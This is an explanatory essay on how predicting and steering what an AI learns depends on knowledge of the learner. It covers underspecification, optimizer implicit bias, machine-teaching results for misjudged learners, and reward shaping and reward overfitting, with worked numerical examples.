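# How Much Steering an AI Depends on Knowing How It Learns

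## Training signals, learners and what a signal leaves open

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, which adjusts a neural network's many internal values, its weights, in small steps until the network's outputs score well on a measure that people have chosen. Designers shape the behaviour indirectly by supplying a training signal, which can be examples, labels, preferences or rewards, and a learner turns that signal into behaviour. The learner consists of the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that computes each change to the weights) and settings such as the size of each step. Two learners can turn the same signal into different behaviour, so anyone who picks a signal to get a certain result relies on assumptions about how the learner works, even if only vague ones.

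One can write training as a function:

model = Train(signal, architecture, starting weights, optimizer and settings, random seed)

The random seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a training run. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), which compares network types on an engineering task, lists the starting weights and the order of the data batches as two of these.

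*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version of the same idea. Everything the designer wants to vary goes into a list of numbers z. An algorithm A maps z to a trained model A(z), and an output function φ measures something about that model, such as its error on new data. The combined function f(z) = φ(A(z)) maps the training setup to measured behaviour. A consists of a long chain of updates, s(t+1) = h(s(t), z), where s(t) holds the weights and the optimizer's running records after step t. If the designer fixes every random element, the same z gives the same model each time. But the chain is so long that, for a large network, the only sure way to find out which model it produces is usually to run it.

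Developers train large language models in several stages, each with a different signal. Pretraining starts from random weights and a very large body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing the summed log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often pairs of instructions and good responses.

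In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from a program that checks an answer or from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. With a reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to a reference version of itself. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on the starting model because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. So in every stage after pretraining, the product of the earlier stages is part of the learner, and applying one fine-tuning dataset to two base models gives the same signal to two different learners.

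### One training point, three models

Suppose a linear model with two weights predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 and trains on a single point, the input (1, 2) with target 5. It fits perfectly when w1 + 2·w2 = 5. This is one equation in two unknowns, so the weight pairs (w1, w2) that fit perfectly form a line, which includes (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. For the squared error ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², the gradient is (prediction − 5) times (1, 2), so every step moves w2 twice as far as w1. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the first prediction is 0, which is 5 too low. The first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2), which brings the weights to (0.5, 1) and the prediction to 2.5. The second step adds (0.25, 0.5). The shortfall halves with each step, and the weights settle at (1,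 2).

If the weights start at (3, 0) instead, the prediction is already 3, so there is less to correct. The first step moves them to (3.2, 0.4), and they settle at (3.4, 0.8).

A third learner starts at zero but uses an optimizer that moves both weights by equal steps. They rise together until three times their common value equals 5, at (1.67, 1.67). Adam, a widely used default, behaves like this because it divides each weight's step by a measure of that weight's past gradients, which here cancels the factor of two. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam and its relatives AdaGrad and RMSProp, when started at zero, end at weights of equal size whenever a perfect fit exists whose weights are equal in size and have the same signs as the first step.

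| Optimizer | Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 |
| Equal steps | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 1.67 |

All three models have zero training error, so training error cannot distinguish them. The usual next check, testing on data held back from training, may not distinguish them either. Suppose x2 is twice x1 everywhere in the designer's data. A held-out point might then be (2, 4) with target 10, and all three models output 10. They differ only on inputs unlike the training data, such as (1, 0). A model's behaviour on such inputs is called its out-of-distribution behaviour.

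### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to having too few equations for the number of unknowns, and give the example of a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference, not β and D separately.

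Setting β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does setting β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but one infected person passes the disease to 3 others in the first case and to 1.4 in the second. At the peak, about 30 percent of the population is ill in the first case and under 5 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, and some pairs of equally good fits had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

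Underspecification differs from a wrong signal. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the label in the training data, so the signal rewarded the mistake, and one would expect every identically trained model to make it. Under underspecification, the training data do not favour the bad solution over the good one, so two runs that differ only in their random seed may learn different solutions. Language model training is also underspecified. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that two language models can have practically the same test loss and still behave in markedly different ways.

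### Settling the difference

In the linear case, a well-chosen second data point leaves only one perfect fit. If the designer adds the input (1, 0) with target 1, that fit is (1, 2), and every learner that reaches zero error ends there, wherever it starts and whatever optimizer it uses. The choice of point matters far more than the number of points, since a thousand more examples with x2 equal to twice x1 would leave the whole line of perfect fits in place. The designer also has to know that (1, 0) is the input to worry about and what the right answer to it is.

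A designer who knows how the learner works can predict the result before training begins, without any new data. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that in linear problems of this kind, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. If the weights start at (a, b), the output on (1, 0) after training is therefore 1 + 0.8a − 0.4b.

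The formula also shows what the designer needs to know about training, and how accurately. Step size and batch size don't affect the output, provided that training converges, so the designer can be wrong about both and still forecast it correctly. An error of 0.1 in the first starting weight shifts the output by 0.08. Believing that the start is (0, 0) when it is (3, 0) puts the forecast off by 2.4, and mistaking an equal-step optimizer for gradient descent puts it off by 0.67. If a random seed draws both starting weights independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a designer who does not know the draw can forecast only a spread of outputs, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. Which facts matter also depends on the optimizer. For natural gradient descent, a variant that measures distance between weights differently, Gunasekar and colleagues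 found that the step size changes the end point.

With the same knowledge, a designer can change the learner instead of the signal. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that, for any perfect fit chosen in advance, there are starting weights from which gradient descent converges to it. In the example, gradient descent reaches (3, 1) if it starts at (2, −1).

Deep networks have no formula this simple, and the result of training them may depend less on their starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats the loss of the starting weights' influence as a property of the optimizer, because noisy, finite training steps can erase part of that influence.

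### Inductive bias and optimization dynamics

Much of what a designer would want to know about a learner falls under two headings. The first is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training signal equally well. In the example, gradient descent is biased toward weights near their starting values, and the equal-step optimizer is biased toward weights of equal size. Some bias is unavoidable because the data alone do not determine the output on (1, 0).

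Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only rank them. His running example is a polynomial with enough terms to take almost any shape and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a straight line to points on a straight line, because using the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit, but it uses those terms when the points lie on a complicated curve. The architecture and explicit penalties are the familiar sources of such preferences. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer is another source, which people have neglected because they have judged optimizers mainly by speed. They think this matters most for large pretrained models, where it is too late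 to change the architecture but still possible to change the optimizer used for fine-tuning.

Optimization dynamics is the path the weights take during training, including what the network learns first and where training stops. The stopping point alone can change the result. If the first run of the example stops after two steps, the weights are (0.75, 1.5) and the output on (1, 0) is 0.75.

The order in which a network learns also depends on the optimizer and the batch size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. An idealized form of Muon, a newer optimizer, learns all the components together and finishes the weak ones first. Stopping early would therefore leave a simple approximation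 of the target under gradient descent and a partial version of all of it under Muon. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that small, noisy batches restore the strongest-first order in Muon, so a claim that an optimizer learns simple things first may hold only at some batch sizes.

### Three ways to steer

A designer who wants a particular behaviour can predict what training will do, train and test and adjust, or supply so much signal that little about the behaviour is left undetermined.

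Prediction means evaluating the training function, at least roughly, without running it in full. In the linear example this takes one line of algebra. For large models, prediction works well for a few quantities. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier runs, forecast a model's final pretraining loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget, and some benchmark scores have since become predictable too (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, treat such forecasts as queries to a single "training response function". They registered a forecast for a public run of a 535-billion-parameter model before its results came in.

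Most behaviour is much further from this. Biderman and colleagues consider an image generator meant to show women in a given profession at the rate found in US labour statistics, and ask what share of women its training images should contain. Setting that share to the target rate does not make the generator match it, and they know of no training method that does.

Training, testing and adjusting requires less theory. The designer trains from (3, 0), tries the input (1, 0), finds 3.4 where 1 was wanted, changes something and trains again. Much practical work is done this way. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams rarely finish training on human preferences in one pass, because they keep revising the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models. Biderman and colleagues describe a common view that this approach is enough as long as systems keep improving. They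 grant that it has succeeded but object that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. The method also needs a test that happens to include the input where the models differ.

The remaining approach is to add signal, as with the point (1, 0), until every learner that fits it must behave in nearly the same way. More data helps only under some conditions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) model a network as a compressor that adopts a more complex rule once the rule shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to state it. On this account, more data can move a learner from a simple shortcut to a better, more complex feature. In other regimes, more data leads the learner to adopt complex but unreliable cues, and a smaller dataset would have been safer. No dataset covers every input to a system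 that accepts any text, so some of the system's behaviour will always depend on the learner's inductive bias.

Real projects mix the three approaches, which require very different amounts of knowledge from the designer. The extra point (1, 0) worked for any learner that could fit it, while the forecast of 3.4 needed the right optimizer and starting weights. The question of how much steering an AI depends on knowing how it learns therefore has two parts: how accurate a forecast of training must be before a designer can rely on it, and for which behaviours testing or additional signal can replace the forecast.

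## What teaching theory says about a teacher who misjudges the learner

Machine teaching is the mathematical study of how to choose examples for a learner. A learning algorithm turns a set of examples into a model. The teacher already knows which model the learner should end up with and looks for the smallest set of examples that leads there. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares this to sending a coded message. The teacher encodes the target model as examples and the learning algorithm decodes them, so a teacher who is wrong about the decoder may transmit the wrong model. The theory is useful here because it quantifies both the teacher's mistake and the damage it does.

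Good teaching can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where the correct label is "yes" above the threshold and "no" below it. To locate it to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples, or about 10 if it can choose its own questions and halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher needs only two examples, one on each side of the threshold and at most 0.001 apart. The teacher only has to know about the learner that it uses thresholds and fits every example.

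Other reductions in the number of examples depend on the learner's inductive bias. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher can again teach it any such boundary, in any number of dimensions, with two examples chosen so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. A learner without this preference for the middle could fit the same two examples with a boundary almost anywhere between them.

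### The teacher's optimization problem

Zhu and colleagues write teaching as a problem on two levels. In a common case it is:

minimize ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + c·|D| over teaching sets D,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimizes Σ loss(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖² over the examples in D

Here θ* denotes the target weights, θ̂ the weights the learner ends with, |D| the number of examples, and c the cost of each example. The second line is the learner's own training problem, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The teacher cannot evaluate the first line without solving the second, so it needs to know the learning algorithm. Demonstrations or rewards can replace labelled examples.

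Fitting a line through the origin shows how much λ can matter. If the target slope is 2, a learner without a penalty learns it exactly from the example (1, 2), which lies on the target line. A learner with λ = 0.5 shrinks its estimate and gets a slope of 2/1.5 = 1.33 from the same example. The teacher has to give this learner the example (1, 3), which is not on the target line, to get a slope of 3/1.5 = 2. That example would teach the learner without a penalty a slope of 3.

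Zhu and colleagues arrange teaching problems by how much the teacher knows about the learner. With a clear-box learner, the teacher knows the whole algorithm, including the starting weights and learning rate if the learner trains by gradient descent. With a black-box learner, the teacher can only supply data and observe how well the result performs. Grey boxes fall in between. For example, the teacher might know that the learner uses a penalty but not how strong it is.

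A teacher can deal with this grey box by asking the learner a question or by choosing examples that make λ unimportant. After teaching (1, 2), the teacher can ask for a prediction at 1, get 1.33 and work out that λ = 0.5. Adding the example (1, 3) then gives a slope of (2 + 3)/(2 + 0.5) = 2. Alternatively, a teacher who can use large inputs hardly needs to know λ, because the example (100, 200) produces a slope of 1.9999 if λ is 0.5 and 1.99 if λ is 50. Neither way works if the teacher is confident of a wrong λ and sees no reason to check.

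### Errors about the prior and the learning rate

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how such mistakes affect the teaching of one type of learner. This learner has a finite list of hypotheses and a score Q(h) for each hypothesis h. The starting scores, Q₀(h), are its prior. Every example that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies that hypothesis's score by (1 − η), where η is between 0 and 1, and other examples leave the score unchanged. To act, the learner picks a hypothesis at random with probability proportional to its score. Devidze and colleagues call η the learning rate, since it sets how strongly one example counts. At η = 1, a single contradiction eliminates a hypothesis.

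The teacher wants the learner's expected error to be at most ε. Because the labels are correct, the right hypothesis h* keeps its full score, so the teacher only has to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The teacher adds examples until the scores of the wrong hypotheses, each weighted by its error rate, add up to no more than ε·Q₀(h*). The teacher calculates all this in advance from assumed values of Q₀ and η.

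Suppose the teacher knows η but misjudges the prior, with an estimate of each starting score that lies between (1 − δ1) and (1 + δ2) times the true one. Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner's error is then at most

ε(1 + δ2)/(1 − δ1).

If the target is ε = 0.05 and the teacher's estimates are off by up to 20 percent in either direction, the bound is 0.05 × 1.2/0.8 = 0.075. The teaching set is no larger than the one a perfectly informed teacher would need for an error of 0.033. A teacher who suspects mistakes of this size can therefore aim for 0.033 to guarantee 0.05. The loss stays small because each example multiplies the true score and the teacher's estimate of it by the same factor, so a 20 percent mistake at the start is still a 20 percent mistake after fifty examples. The guarantee weakens as δ1 approaches 1, which happens if the teacher almost rules out a hypothesis to which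 the learner gives substantial weight.

The effect of misjudging η compounds with each example. Suppose a learner starts with two hypotheses with equal scores, one right and one always wrong. A teacher who assumes η = 0.9 expects each example to cut the wrong hypothesis to a tenth of its score, so the teacher stops after two examples, expecting 1 percent of the original score to remain. If η is really 0.1, the wrong hypothesis keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of its score, and the learner picks it with probability 0.81/1.81, or about 45 percent of the time.

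Devidze and colleagues prove that for any ε and any size of mistake about η, there are problems in which a teacher who overestimates η leaves the learner with an error of at least 1/2. Their proof uses the same two hypotheses, but the learner starts out favouring the wrong one. With the numbers above, the starting odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and the learner ends up wrong 80 percent of the time. The table shows several such cases for ε = 0.05. Its last column gives the number of examples the same stopping rule would require if the teacher knew the true η.

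| Assumed η | True η | Starting odds, wrong to right | Examples given | Error the teacher expects | Actual error | Examples required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 2 | 1% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 | 2 | 5% | 80% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 to 1 | 5 | 3% | 5% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 200 million to 1 | 32 | 5% | 51% | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 29 | 4% | almost 0 | 2 |

The theorem describes the worst case, which for small mistakes requires a learner with an extreme starting belief. If the teacher believes η is 0.5 when it is 0.45, the mistake does almost no harm to a learner without a strong opinion. It is ruinous only if the learner starts nearly certain of the wrong answer, because the teacher then plans a long series of examples and the mistake compounds with each one. Underestimating η wastes examples but doesn't reduce accuracy. In the last row, the teacher gives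 29 examples when two would have been enough.

Devidze and colleagues also ran simulations on a task of telling moths from butterflies, with 160 labelled images, 67 hypotheses and a true η of 0.5. Teaching still worked well when they distorted the prior by as much as 80 percent. But the learner's error could be high when the teacher overestimated η, and the teaching set could become very large when the teacher underestimated it. They note that an earlier study of learners trained by gradient descent found a similar sensitivity to the learning rate.

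### Why the stopping rule causes most of the damage

A wrong η can mislead the teacher about which examples are most useful and when to stop. In Devidze and colleagues' experiments, stopping at the wrong time seemed to be the main cause of failure. A possible explanation comes from their formulas, in which the value of a first example is η times the total starting score of the hypotheses it contradicts, weighted by their error rates. Changing η rescales the value of every candidate equally, so a teacher who picks examples one at a time makes the same first choice whatever η is. A different η can change later choices, but it affects the number of examples from the start.

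The step size had no effect in the earlier linear example because training ran until it converged. A teacher who decides the length of training in advance, instead of waiting for convergence, needs to know how fast the learner learns.

To fix this, Devidze and colleagues propose measuring the learner's progress and stopping when the measured error is low enough. In the first row of the table, the teacher would test the learner after two examples, find it wrong nearly half the time and carry on. The teacher would finish after about 29 examples without ever learning the value of η.

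### Errors about how the learner represents the task

A teacher may also represent the examples differently from the learner, so two photographs that look alike to the teacher may be far apart in the learner's features. Devidze and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case only under a smoothness condition, which limits how many labels a hypothesis can change when the examples shift slightly. Each changed label can multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − η), so at η = 0.5 two changed labels can make the bound four times as large. In the moth and butterfly simulations, the condition held well enough for teaching to work despite moderate noise in the features.

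An experiment with 480 people suggests that a mismatch between a teacher's and a student's representations of a task can matter as much as mistakes in the lesson. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) scored how closely the two representations agreed. Students did about as well with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with a teacher who had an error rate of 40 percent and an alignment of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when the categories formed columns, probably because people did not expect that layout.

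Without a smoothness condition, the teacher may have to label every point. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) construct a set of 2k points with k features, in which every point has either all positive or all negative values. The right label is "yes" for the positive points, and the learner decides by applying a threshold to one feature. A teacher who knows the feature can teach the rule with two examples, the points closest to zero on each side. But each feature has its own pair of closest points. If the teacher leaves out a positive point and the learner uses the feature on which that point is closest to zero, the learner can set its threshold too high and get the point wrong. So a teacher who doesn't know the feature and can't observe the learner has to supply all 2k points, which with 100 features means 200 examples instead of two.

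### Asking the learner instead of knowing it

The benefit of asking the learner what it currently believes is easiest to see when the learner estimates a single number, a case that Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) analyse in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*. Suppose the target is 0 and the learner starts with a guess of 2, which it averages with the examples as if it were one of them. A teacher who knows this supplies −2, which brings the average to 0 at once. A teacher who thinks the guess is 1 supplies −1, which brings the average only to 0.5. This teacher believes the learner has reached 0 and supplies zeros from then on. The error after n examples is then 1/(n + 1), so it takes 19 examples in total to reduce it to 0.05. If the teacher had asked for the learner's estimate after the first example, a second example of −1 would have brought it to 0.

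In a simulation with noisy answers, Melo and colleagues found that a teacher who asked questions needed 4 examples to reach the accuracy that a teacher who didn't ask reached in 20. They then had 62 engineering students estimate the average rent in an unnamed city from a series of example rents. The students whose answers determined the next example learned best. Examples chosen using a fixed model of the student worked little better than random ones, even though the researchers had fitted that model to each student's first three answers.

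*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to a learner that trains step by step. The teacher knows the learner's loss function and optimizer, but cannot see its weights and uses different features from the learner's. The teacher first tests the learner and uses the answers to build a virtual learner, a copy of the real one expressed in the teacher's own features. It then picks the example that would bring the copy closest to the target.

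The number of questions an exam needs depends on how informative the answers are. If the learner is linear and replies with a number or a probability, the teacher can recover the copy exactly with d questions, where d is the number of features the teacher uses. If the learner replies only with a yes or no, the number of questions grows roughly as d², the copy is approximate, and the teacher also has to know the overall size of the learner's weights. One exam is enough if the teacher's and learner's features differ only by a transformation that preserves distances and angles. Otherwise the teacher has to repeat the exam at every step. The teacher doesn't need to know the learning rate in advance either. It can set an exam, give one example, set another exam and calculate the rate from the change. For a learner with 24 features that gives numerical answers, this takes 49 extra samples.

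Liu and colleagues tested the method on telling handwritten sevens from nines. The teacher and the learner each used 24 features, and the learner gave only yes-or-no answers. The questioning teacher at first did about as well as a teacher with full knowledge of the learner, but fell behind later as errors in its copy of the learner began to matter. Asking questions therefore let the teacher work without knowing the learner's weights, features or learning rate, but it still relied on knowing the form of the model and the update rule.

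Dasgupta and colleagues assume a teacher who knows even less. This teacher knows only that the learner will fit every example it receives, that the target is among the learner's hypotheses, and roughly how many hypotheses there are. In each round, the learner gives the teacher its current classifier, and the teacher tests it on all the points and increases the weight of those the classifier gets wrong. A point becomes a teaching example once its weight passes a random threshold, so points the learner keeps getting wrong are most likely to be chosen. If t is the size of the best possible teaching set, X the set of points and H the set of hypotheses, the method needs on the order of t·log|X|·log|H| examples.

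Saving examples requires many tests of the learner. With a million points, a million hypotheses and t = 2, Dasgupta and colleagues' bound is about 720 examples on average (for a 95 percent chance of success), while a teacher who asked nothing might have to label all million points. But the teacher may have to look at about 42 million of the learner's answers. No method can avoid testing the points, because the learner might be considering a rule that is right everywhere except at one point, and the teacher can exclude that rule only by testing the point or teaching it.

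### What does not carry over to large networks

Some of this applies to language models that learn from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, a number and asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides it. They had already measured how often the model made mistakes when checking each divisor. When the example was a number the model checked reliably, the model gave the wrong divisor less than 10 percent of the time. A teacher who ignored these mistakes could pick numbers on which the model failed more than half the time, and on some it always failed. Measuring the learner's mistakes clearly helped, but the task had only five possible answers, and stronger models make almost no errors on it.

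Training a large network breaks several assumptions behind the theorems, including that the set of hypotheses is finite and fairly small. A billion weights of 16 bits each have finitely many settings, but the logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues allows for more than 11 billion teaching examples. Many settings produce the same behavior, so this count is too pessimistic. Dasgupta and colleagues can replace it with a measure of how flexible the learner is, but for neural networks that measure also grows with the number of weights. The exams of Liu and colleagues depend on the learner being linear in its features, but a deep network changes its features as it trains.

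The theorems also assume that the learner can learn the target exactly. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues drop this assumption in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (2020) and have the teacher aim for the best approximation the learner can reach. The designer of a large network usually doesn't know how good that approximation could be. If training stalls at a 10 percent error, the designer cannot tell from the error alone whether the examples were badly chosen or the network cannot do better.

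Finally, the teacher has to recognise when the learner has succeeded. A teacher who watched the learner's progress did not need to know the learning rate, and one who tested every point did not need to know the hypothesis class, but both teachers knew the right answers and could check every input that mattered. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so a designer can test only a sample. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a million.

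## How a reward's effect depends on the learner

One result in reinforcement learning seems to make the learner irrelevant. The learner, or agent, moves through a series of states, and its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each one. Its goal is to maximize the return, a sum of rewards in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that a designer can add

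γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′ without changing which policy is optimal. The function Φ can give each state any number, as long as end states get zero. Designers use such terms for reward shaping, which means paying the agent for progress so that it learns faster than it would from a single reward at the end.

The proof is to sum the added terms along the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first term is −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), the second is −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and continuing this way, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the policies' order stays the same.

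The theorem helps only if the agent reaches an optimal policy. Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The best possible return, V, is 1 from one step away, 0.9 from two steps away and 0.81 from three. The table shows the reward for the next step if the designer adds no shaping, sets Φ equal to V, or sets Φ equal to −V.

| Shaping | Step toward the goal | Step away from it | Choice of an agent that maximizes the next reward | Choice of an agent that maximizes the return |
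|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Either | Toward |
| Φ = V | 0 | −0.171 | Toward | Toward |
| Φ = −V | 0 | +0.171 | Away | Toward |

Most real agents fall between these two, because they stop training early or explore only part of their environment. The designer also has to know the agent's discount factor. If the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the agent discounts by 0.9, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent gets a higher return by staying in states where Φ is high.

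In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto separated the reward, which the agent tries to maximize, from the fitness, by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states their problem as finding the reward R that maximizes the average of F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy the learner A ends up with under R, and F is that policy's fitness. If A always finds an optimal policy, no reward works better than the fitness itself. Otherwise, a different reward may produce a better policy, and the best choice depends on A.

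In one test by Singh and colleagues, an agent has to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The fitness is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. They tried many rewards on an agent that used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state. The best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. The smaller penalty for being only hungry gives the agent a reason to drink before it has ever eaten.

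A designer can also change the reward as the learner changes. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops a method in which an expert observes the agent's current policy and recomputes the reward during training. In a navigation task, three agents with the same goal but different starting policies receive different rewards.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

In practice, few designers calculate rewards from a model of the learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers wanted to know whether a reward tuned this way works only for the learner it was tuned on.

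They call a reward r₁ overfit to a learning context if it does better than another reward r₂ in that context but worse on average over a wider range of contexts. A context consists of the algorithm, its settings and the environment. This adapts the usual meaning of overfitting by replacing models with rewards and data with learners.

Their test environment was Hungry Thirsty, a version of the task that Singh and colleagues used. The agent has 200 steps on a small grid that has walls, food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Performance is the number of steps without hunger. A reward consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true objective is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1].

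Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped the combinations that plainly favoured staying hungry, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents at every setting they compared and added up the agents' true performance over all of training. They used these totals to rank the rewards at each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that human experts had written.

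| Comparison | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Each of the other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two rewards picked at random keep the same order 56 percent of the time, which is little better than a coin flip. Knowing which of two rewards worked better at one discount factor is therefore almost no help in predicting which will work better at another.

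Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each score averages only ten agents and noise lowers rank correlations. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the experiments. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and 107 with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly. In 30 further runs this gap narrowed to about 139,000 against 15,000, as expected for a pair chosen because it was extreme. The evidence on algorithms is weaker overall, because only the correlation between PPO and A2C was statistically significant. These two algorithms also had the same best reward, the true objective.

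The scores cover all of training, so they measure how quickly an agent learns as well as what it learns. Two rewards that eventually lead to the same policy can therefore swap places in the ranking without contradicting the shaping theorem.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried about four rewards each, and 97 percent added shaping even though every available algorithm could learn from the true objective.

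Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031. The criterion for overfitting was fairly loose, however, because it counted anyone who had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if they had used a different one.

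Many participants also made mistakes that no learner could have corrected. In 53 percent of cases, the optimal policy for the submitted reward failed to solve the task in at least one layout. One person reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. With this reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water forever and collect 0.3 on nearly every step, because a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. The participant had ranked the states by how good they were, but the agent maximizes total reward over time. Designers need to know this about every reinforcement learner, yet 83 percent of the experts reasoned about individual states in a similar way.

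These results come from one small gridworld with a known measure of success. The near-zero correlations may not hold for other tasks, especially ones where the agents have plenty of time to learn.

### Searching for rewards automatically

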